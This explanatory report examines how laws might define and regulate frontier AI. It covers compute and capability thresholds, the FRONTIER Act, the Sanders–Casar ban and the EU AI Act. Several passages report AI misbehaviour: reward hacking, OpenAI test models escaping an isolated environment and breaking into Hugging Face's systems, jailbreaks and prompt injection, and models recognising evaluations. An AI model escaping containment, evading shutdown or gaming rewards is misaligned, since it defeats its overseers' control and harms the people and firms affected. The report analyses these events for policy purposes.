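# Legal obligations for the most capable AI: monitoring, deployment restrictions and international coordination

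## What is frontier-capability AI, and why might it need rules of its own?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, develop these models and offer them for work such as programming, financial analysis and biological research. Frontier AI regulation concerns these companies' duties. Its central question is whether a law should create a highest capability tier, a class of models that carry the strictest duties because of what they can do, or whether the rules for other software and AI products are enough. The documents in this debate differ in how far they bind developers. A law in force is binding, a bill binds nobody until a legislature passes it, and a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when it chooses.

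### From training to deployment

A model is trained on a very large collection of text, code and other data. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make later predictions slightly better. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, is a rough measure of a model's scale, and some laws use it to define which models they cover.

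A later stage of training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, which is sometimes the wrong behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a risky or unintended shortcut. The problem grows when the model works as an AI agent, using tools such as a web browser or a command line to pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. Agents can now run for a long time. In Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), a developer at the software firm Clio describes leaving Anthropic's model alone overnight with a task across six code repositories, which it worked on for more than 18 hours.

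OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes, which are computing environments that limit what it can reach. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In the final stage, deployment, people outside the company gain access. The model must pass a safety review before each new stage. Throughout all three, OpenAI runs evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. Other developers have similar plans. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared their policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they set out when evaluations must happen and state an intention to draw out a model's full abilities, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

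A developer can keep a model's weights on servers it controls and let customers use the model through a chatbot or a programming interface (an API). It can then still change the safeguards or cut off a customer. It can also publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, but nobody can recall the copies. A developer may also release one set of weights as more than one product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents the two as configurations of a single model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

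### Capability levels in the developers' own frameworks

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers extra duties once a model reaches it. The most detailed examples come from safety frameworks, which are developers' written policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at "High" significantly increases an existing risk, while a model at "Critical" creates a meaningful risk of a new kind.

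In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is Critical if, with tools but without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Under the 2025 text, staff must halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

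In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named a new model, Astra, as the company's first at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits. Because Astra might have seen some of that material in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent high-severity flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led sessions, it also broke out of a hardened browser, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI's own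 leadership was responsible for judging whether this satisfied the instruction to halt, under the oversight of a board committee.

Anthropic uses a different scale for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 capabilities relate to making weapons that already exist, and CB-2 capabilities to making novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, places that model at CB-1. Its test results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. These weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. OpenAI's biological levels are roughly similar, in that High covers helping novices with known threats and Critical includes helping experts with new ones. But OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated biological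 threat alone, so a regulator could not simply treat the two scales as equivalent.

These levels are useful as drafts for a law, but unlike a statute, they can be rewritten by the company that must obey them. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 as its models approached the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, lists new thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi criticised an earlier change, objecting that Anthropic had once asked whether a model could significantly help people who wanted to make such weapons, and now asked only whether it could replace the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists, a strictly harder test to meet. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold once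 the evidence improves, but outsiders have trouble telling such a revision from a convenient one, particularly where the finding rests on judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which assessed the public evidence behind Anthropic's finding on that model, drew attention to that finding's dependence on human-intensive evaluations.

Some of this material already has legal weight. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the baseline requirements of California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The High and Critical levels remain company policy.

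### Three problems for a regulator

The best-known argument for special rules predates all of these models. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made it in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with 24 authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies. They proposed rules for highly capable general models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they wanted, above all testing, have to happen before anyone knows whether the danger is real. They excluded narrow systems, such as a model that only searches for toxic compounds, because they thought more targeted law suited those systems better. They argued that three problems set frontier models apart from most other software.

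The white paper calls the first the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's average error on its training task tends to fall smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills can improve abruptly. The white paper's examples include modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, though researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. Testers cannot try every task that a general model might perform. Abilities also grow after release, when users fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), connect it to tools, or discover that it does better when told to reason step by step. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says that a few days of internal evaluations had led the company to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. This partly supports the argument, because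 it shows how quickly a developer's view of its own model can change. But the tests found the ability before release, so the episode is better evidence for compulsory testing than for the fear that dangerous abilities will go unseen.

The deployment safety problem arises because developers have no reliable way to specify everything a model should and should not do. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find "jailbreaks", wordings that get round the refusal. Attackers can also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. In 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining requests, about one in twelve, are left to other defences, including automated classifiers and a rule that gives a small group of testers first access to the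 most advanced cyber functions. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards and found that, of the models compared, it refused the smallest share of malicious requests and helped with the largest share of legitimate security work. Raising one of these rates tends to lower the other, and OpenAI warned Astra's users to expect interruptions to legitimate work.

This problem now extends beyond deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* noted that the public had never had access to the versions involved. The article also raised the danger of an insider with access to a "helpful-only" variant, which researchers use in evaluations and which lacks the usual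 refusals. A law that applied only after release would cover neither case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described growing risks from increasingly capable systems and tied them to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence on Astra.

The last of the three is the proliferation problem. Training a frontier model is expensive but running one costs far less, so many more people can afford to misuse such a model than to make it. Models spread when developers publish the weights, thieves steal them, or competitors reproduce the result. Anderljung and colleagues cite examples of this spread. Meta gave researchers restricted access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Within about seven months of OpenAI announcing GPT-3, DeepMind had developed a model that performed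 better on many tests. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT by training LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model.

Commercial safeguards now target distillation, the last of these techniques. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with a feature that prevents API customers from editing the model's earlier context, which the company says makes large-scale copying harder. The feature applies only to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. It is evidence that Anthropic takes copying seriously, but not of how much copying succeeds.

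### The dispute over a separate tier

Opponents of a separate tier can point out, as Anderljung and colleagues concede, that the harm often depends on a context the developer cannot see. A model that drafts a company's internal messages can draft propaganda equally well. Opponents can therefore argue that the law should regulate uses and users, as it does for most tools, because a duty on the model also burdens every harmless user. People also disagree about which abilities are dangerous in themselves. The white paper counted highly persuasive disinformation among them, but two years later, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse.

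A second objection is that much of the necessary law already exists. Computer intrusion is a crime whatever tool the intruder uses, and people who suffer harm can sue. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describing the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. The case would support the objection if it was brought under general law, but if it was brought under California's frontier statute, it would be an example of special rules in use. Either way, the suit came after the harm, and compensation is a poor remedy for the mass casualties that the frameworks address.

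The objection about competition is harder to answer. Evaluations, security teams and lawyers cost much the same however many customers a company has, so strict duties burden smaller challengers most. Large firms also employ many of the people who know enough to write the standards. The white paper had co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a shorter summary of the white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called suspicion about this "healthy" and left open how to prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it supervises.

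They reply to the worry about overreach by arguing that the duties can stay narrow. They expected a frontier model to cost upwards of hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, so the rules would apply to a "handful" of well-resourced companies and place few or no burdens on anyone else. This addresses the worry for small developers and for the many businesses that build on other companies' models. It is less reassuring for a company about to join the handful, which would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete. And if the price of a given capability falls, a threshold that covers five firms today may cover fifty later, unless the legislature changes it.

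The argument for regulating the use of AI rather than the model looks weakest in the cases that the highest tier is meant to cover. Rules for hospitals, banks or power companies do not reach criminals or hostile states, who will not register as users. In the Hugging Face incident, there was no customer to regulate because the developer was running its own models in its own test. The argument remains good for abilities whose harm is smaller, reversible or mainly dependent on context.

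A law for the most capable AI could impose four kinds of duty: monitoring of models and developers, compulsory safety protocols, restrictions on deployment and on disclosing what a model can do, and coordination with other countries. No US federal law yet combines them. The accord that the heads of leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary. In early December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no consensus in Congress on which ideas could make it into final legislation. The leading proposals it listed include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports. Some lawmakers also want companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems after a breach, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning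 AI that exceeds human intelligence. None of the proposals on that list deals with coordination between countries.

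## How can a law tell which models belong in the highest tier?

A law that places stricter duties on some models needs a trigger, a rule that determines which models or companies those duties cover. Legislators have four main options: the compute used in training, the capabilities shown in tests, the size or spending of the developer, and a regulator's decision. A good trigger should closely track how dangerous a model is and let companies know in advance whether the duties apply to them. These aims conflict because the quantities that are easiest to measure are only loosely related to what a model can do.

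### Training compute

Most laws and bills start with the amount of compute used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its stricter class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI statute sets the threshold at 10^26. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July as H.R. 9925, uses the same figure. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, also uses 10^26, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The House version generally defines an "advanced" system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence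 ban*.

Developers can estimate the total before training starts, using a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights. For each training token, the hardware performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how every weight should change. Training a model with 10^11 parameters (100 billion) on 2 × 10^13 tokens (20 trillion) therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU and Sanders–Casar thresholds but well below the 10^26 in the other American texts. With ten times the parameters and the same data, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which exceeds all of these thresholds.

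The example also shows how a developer just above a threshold could get below it. If the developer of the smaller model cut its training data by a fifth, the total would drop to 9.6 × 10^24 and the EU presumption would no longer apply. The model would probably be only slightly weaker.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that nobody has to test the model first. Developers know their training plans in advance, so a law can impose duties before a dangerous ability appears. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) accept that laws often use proxies, but their main objection is that compute is becoming a worse one. They add that no research shows models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. That figure appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor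 vetoed in 2024, and most of the bill's supporters meant it as a rough way to cover the models that came after GPT-4.

### What a compute count misses

One reason is the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The rule of thumb describes only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict tokens. When lawmakers first wrote compute thresholds, people assumed that pretraining took about 99% of the total compute. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20% and expected that share to grow. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and the later stages make up 20% of the total. The total is then about 1.1 × 10^26, so a 10^26 threshold covers the model only if the later stages count. The FRONTIER Act counts them, but this only partly solves the problem, because reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability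 with relatively little compute.

The count excludes compute used at run time. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and on many tasks it does better when it can write for longer. Running the 10^11-parameter model takes roughly 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a million tokens of reasoning take 2 × 10^17. The model would have to produce 6 × 10^13 tokens to use as much compute as its training did. A customer with a large budget can therefore get noticeably better results from the same weights without changing the legal count of 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

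Distillation causes a different problem, because a small model can learn from a large one's answers. Training a model with 10^10 parameters on 2 × 10^12 tokens of those answers would take only 1.2 × 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of the EU's figure, and the model could still pick up some of the larger one's skills. OpenAI's early reasoning models show that a smaller model can match or outperform larger ones in some subjects. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1 alongside a much smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

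More efficient training has the same effect more slowly. If a better method reaches a given ability with a quarter of the compute, a model that once took 1.2 × 10^26 operations takes 3 × 10^25 and falls below the American threshold. Cheaper hardware also lets more companies cross the threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier, so a fixed threshold can become too loose for the most efficient developers and too strict for ordinary ones at the same time. To address the second problem, SB 1047 also set a minimum of $100 million for the cost of the training compute.

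Even the way to count training compute is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, runs that crash and restart from an earlier point, and experimental techniques that add nothing. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications, but does not mention the rest. Harder cases will arise if models go on learning after release, because all their use might then count as training. It is also unclear whether a small model should be covered if it uses a better architecture that a covered model discovered. Each question has several reasonable answers, so two American states with the same threshold could disagree about the same model, and a company near the threshold has good reason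 to prefer the answer that keeps it below.

### The developer's size and spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover large developers instead of particular models. The trigger could be a company's total annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute. Frontier firms have to spend heavily whichever technique is producing the gains, so this trigger should still work after a change like the one o1 brought. They estimated that five to ten American firms were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to develop frontier systems.

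They also argue that many of the risks come from the company as a whole. A developer has to protect research secrets that are not part of any model and stop insiders from sabotaging its safety systems. A law that regulates the company can cover these activities, as well as models the company never releases. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers this way, since those firms' products change too quickly for product-by-product rules. The argument still leaves a role for rules about models and uses, but a smaller one.

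Spending is also an imperfect trigger. A company might spend billions on AI for self-driving cars and never build a general-purpose model, while a small team that distils or steals a powerful model spends very little. A spending threshold therefore works better when combined with evidence of what the company is building.

The FRONTIER Act makes such a combination, with three tiers of company:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.
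- A large frontier developer has also had revenue of more than $50 million, and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, over the preceding 36 months.
- A very large frontier developer has had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

Only very large developers would face assessments by independent verifiers, which are outside organisations that the government licenses. The sums cover three years, so $1 billion of spending averages about $333 million a year, and $50 million of revenue averages less than $17 million. California's statute reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. The House bill would therefore apply to a well-funded start-up long before California's law does.

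But a company must pass both financial tests. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even if it used the model heavily internally. That is strange for a law about catastrophic risk, since the Hugging Face incident involved models the public had never been able to use. Lawmakers could easily fix this by letting very high spending qualify a company on its own.

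The bill's accounting rules are more careful. Its spending test counts a cost the same way whether a company books it as an expense or spreads it over several years. It also adds together the figures of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot avoid the test by splitting itself up. However, the definition of an affiliate may contain a drafting error. The July text defines it as an entity that controls another, or is under control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly.

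A more serious problem is that the official in charge, an Under Secretary of Commerce, could only raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The bill requires the official to set them so that they cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the others, allowing for advances in efficiency. Those advances are often a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let a smaller training run produce a dangerous model. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, but if a review found that the compute threshold should be lower, only Congress could lower it. The other texts divide this power differently.

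| Law or bill | Status | Main trigger | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | European Commission |
| California's frontier statute | In force | More than 10^26 operations; $500 million of annual revenue for the heavier duties | State legislature |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | More than 10^26 operations, then revenue and spending | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only; otherwise Congress |
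| S. 2938, as described by Biometric Update | Proposed | More than 10^26 operations | Secretary of Energy proposes, Congress approves |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as described by The Standard | Proposed | At least 10^25 operations for "advanced" AI | Secretary of a new AI department, every year |

Letting an official raise a threshold is safer than letting them lower it if the main fear is a regulator that keeps extending its reach, because a higher threshold covers fewer models. The power to lower it matters more if the main fear is a small, efficient and dangerous model, which could fall below the existing threshold.

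### Tiers based on capability or harm

A law could avoid proxies by classifying models by what they can do. *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, uses three properties. Strong autonomy means performing many-step tasks or taking complex real-world actions without much human oversight. Strong generality means having a wide range of uses, including tasks the system was not specifically trained for, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. Strong intelligence means matching human experts on the tasks the model does best and, if the model is general, across a broad range of tasks.

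A system's tier, from 0 to 3, is the number of these properties it has, and the safety requirements rise with the tier. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, is in tier 1 because it is highly intelligent but neither autonomous nor general. The institute put OpenAI's o3 model in tier 2, for generality and intelligence. Tier 3 is for systems strong in all three, which the institute equates with artificial general intelligence. A developer would have to prove mathematically that such a system was controllable.

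The count is easy to understand, but each of the three judgements is open to dispute. "Significant human oversight" has no unit of measurement, and a model can match experts in programming while failing at tasks that a child finds easy. Claude Opus 5.5, which worked for more than 18 hours without supervision in the Clio example, seems to satisfy all three definitions, so a category meant for a future technology would probably now include a commercial product. The category requires a mathematical proof that nobody can yet supply, so it would in practice ban such products.

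Even this scheme defines its final tier by compute. Tier 4 covers any system that uses more than 10^27 operations for training or more than 10^20 operations per second at run time, and the institute would prohibit such systems until countries agreed to lift the cap. The run-time limit is meant to close the gap described above, but it is very high. At 2 × 10^11 operations per token, the example model could produce 500 million tokens per second before reaching it.

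*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes sorting systems by expected harm rather than by capability alone. Expected harm combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. In the memo's example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable but a 5% chance might not. The calculation has to include who will use the system, how well they can exploit it, and which safeguards limit them. Under this approach, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could be in different tiers despite sharing their weights, because Fable's safeguards block some dangerous uses.

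The memo ranks three methods for classifying models. Where good data exist, a developer should estimate probabilities and losses, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. Cybersecurity may be suitable for this, since companies already report attacks and small harms from AI will probably show up before large ones. If the estimates are too uncertain, the developer should work through a set of realistic scenarios, with capability tiers as a last resort. Classification would start before training, with a forecast of the model's abilities, and continue after release.

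Expected harm is the right concern, but it makes a poor legal threshold on its own. A company and its regulator could estimate the same model's risk of causing a catastrophe at 1% and 5% without either making an obvious mistake, and small differences like this would decide which duties apply. Such estimates also have no past cases to draw on. Estimating expected harm seems more useful for choosing safeguards once a model is in the highest tier than for deciding whether it belongs there.

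### Defining superintelligence

The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligent AI, so its scope depends on how it defines superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on 3 September that the sponsors had not yet released the full text. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level and, separately, any system able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity.

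The sponsors had narrowed their wording by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition that requires the AI to exceed human performance, and to do so across "most domains". The Standard describes the introduced bills in the same way. The second part of the definition now includes a system able to destroy humanity as well as one able to disempower it.

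The change from "match or exceed" to "exceed" matters because current models arguably already match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so a regulator applying the summary's words might have to ban products that millions of people use. The later version avoids this for now, but it does not specify whether the humans in the comparison are average adults or the leading specialists in each field. It also does not list the domains, which a regulator would need because a model might exceed people in most academic subjects but in very few manual trades. This vagueness is a legal weakness as well as a practical one, because the prohibition carries prison terms and American courts can strike down a criminal law that leaves people guessing at what it forbids.

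The criterion about destroying or disempowering humanity is clearer in meaning but even harder to apply, because nobody can test for that ability directly. A regulator would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as evading shutdown or breaking into secured systems.

The bill may be easiest to apply to those lesser abilities. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview, says that the bill's criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without authorisation, and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down. This differs from the other accounts, likely because the bill has separate restrictions on systems that show dangerous capabilities associated with superintelligence, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes. The sponsors'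 press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, also treats some dangerous capabilities separately from the ban.

A regulator could test for abilities like these today, but the test would catch existing models that few people would call superintelligent, such as the OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's systems without authorisation in July 2026. S. 2938 uses a combination of features instead. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill's programme would have to examine AI that can work alone for long periods, matches or exceeds human thinking in most fields, and might be able to alter itself. Requiring several features together reduces false alarms, though the comparison with human thinking is still vague.

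### Can capability be measured well enough for law?

A specific capability, such as carrying out a cyberattack alone, is much easier to test than general intelligence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, built a simulated company network to test this capability. The attack on the network has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten.

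This is good evidence that the ability exists, since one complete run is enough to show that, but weaker evidence of how reliable it is. With only ten attempts, three successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six successes with one from about 26% to 88%. If a law set its threshold at success in half of all attempts, these results would be too uncertain to show whether either version met it. The network also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so it was an easier target than a well-protected company. The results depend on the token budget too, as AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and has found that models get further when they can use more. A legal threshold would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the token budget, or two honest testers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

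Tests can also become too easy to distinguish the strongest models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Such a test can still show that a model has passed a lower threshold, such as eight hours, but it cannot separate the strongest models from one another, as a highest tier requires. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench has the same limitation.

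In biology, what matters most is often how much a model helps a person, which no automated test can measure directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted practical tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

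The trial is a useful corrective to written biology tests, on which models had scored very well. But its participants used models from mid-2025, so it does not show that the models of late 2026 are safe. Nearly every such trial will have this problem, because recruiting people, running weeks of laboratory work and analysing the results takes longer than the interval between model releases. A law therefore cannot require a new trial for every classification.

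A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Recognising a test weakens the assumption behind every evaluation, that a model's behaviour in the test predicts its behaviour elsewhere, although it does not prove that the model will hide an ability. Later models may be better at recognising tests.

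Caputo and colleagues list further limits of testing. A model's abilities can be "jagged", strong in one task and weak in a similar one, so a test may miss the dangerous part. A test result is also only a lower bound on what the model can do, because a better prompt or tool might draw out more. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold has an incentive not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that people disagree about which properties are dangerous, and that part of the law's purpose is to help find out. A trigger that required proof of danger would start that inquiry only after its most important question had been answered.

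These problems mostly affect negative results. A convincing positive result, such as a completed attack, is reliable enough to place a model in the highest tier, but a negative result is a much less reliable reason to leave it out. A law could therefore require a developer to treat a model as above the threshold unless the evidence rules that out. OpenAI applied roughly this standard to Astra in August, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities.

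### Designation by a regulator

The EU's AI Act classifies most models by training compute, but the European Commission decides uncertain cases. The Commission can place a model below the threshold of 10^25 operations in the stricter class if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in that class. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the stricter class.

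The FRONTIER Act's definitions include no power to designate models. A developer whose models all stay below 10^26 operations therefore falls outside them, whatever those models can do. A designation power would let the regulator cover a distilled or unusually efficient model without lowering the threshold for everyone.

Designation gives officials more discretion, which companies may reasonably fear, and a contested decision could take months while the model remains in use. The regulator also needs to know that the model exists, so designation works best with a low compute or spending threshold that only requires developers to notify the government. Regulators could then assign models to the highest tier based on capability, with the developer bearing the burden of proof when tests are inconclusive. This would require officials who can judge a disputed evaluation, and Ball and Ramakrishnan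 warn that the American government has very few of them.

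## What do existing frontier-model rules require?

The European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws that impose duties on developers of large general-purpose models. Most of these duties are to write a plan for handling severe risks, publish part of it, and report serious incidents to the authorities. No enacted law has a separate tier for abilities like those that OpenAI calls Critical. The strictest class in each law depends mainly on training compute or revenue, so the duties that apply to Astra are broadly the same as those for a much weaker model above the same threshold.

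### The European Union

The stricter class in the EU's AI Act is general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Article 55 gives their providers, meaning the companies that put them on the EU market, four duties. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from its development, sale or use. They must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. According to the Commission's guidance, a company must also notify the Commission when it learns that it is developing one of the most advanced models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models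 under the microscope* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the risks that providers must address.

A company could interpret such short provisions in many ways. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that don't sign have to show this another way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Meta declined.

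The ten commitments in the Code's Safety and Security chapter set out a procedure for developers. The developer first writes a safety framework that states the levels of risk it will accept, and gives the AI Office a copy. It chooses these levels itself but must justify them to the AI Office. For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks, estimates how likely and how severe they are, and applies safeguards. It may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. By the time the model reaches the market, the AI Office should normally have a report with the test results and the reasons for that decision.

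The chapter also requires outside evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, describes the use of external experts as an obligation of the AI Act itself. But Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, and the Act's preamble refers to internal or independent external testing. The duty is therefore fairly clear for signatories but much less clear for non-signatories such as Meta.

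For incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods that start when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or a model copying its own weights elsewhere
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

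These are deadlines for a first report, which may be incomplete. The developer must then send updates and a final report.

### California, New York and Illinois

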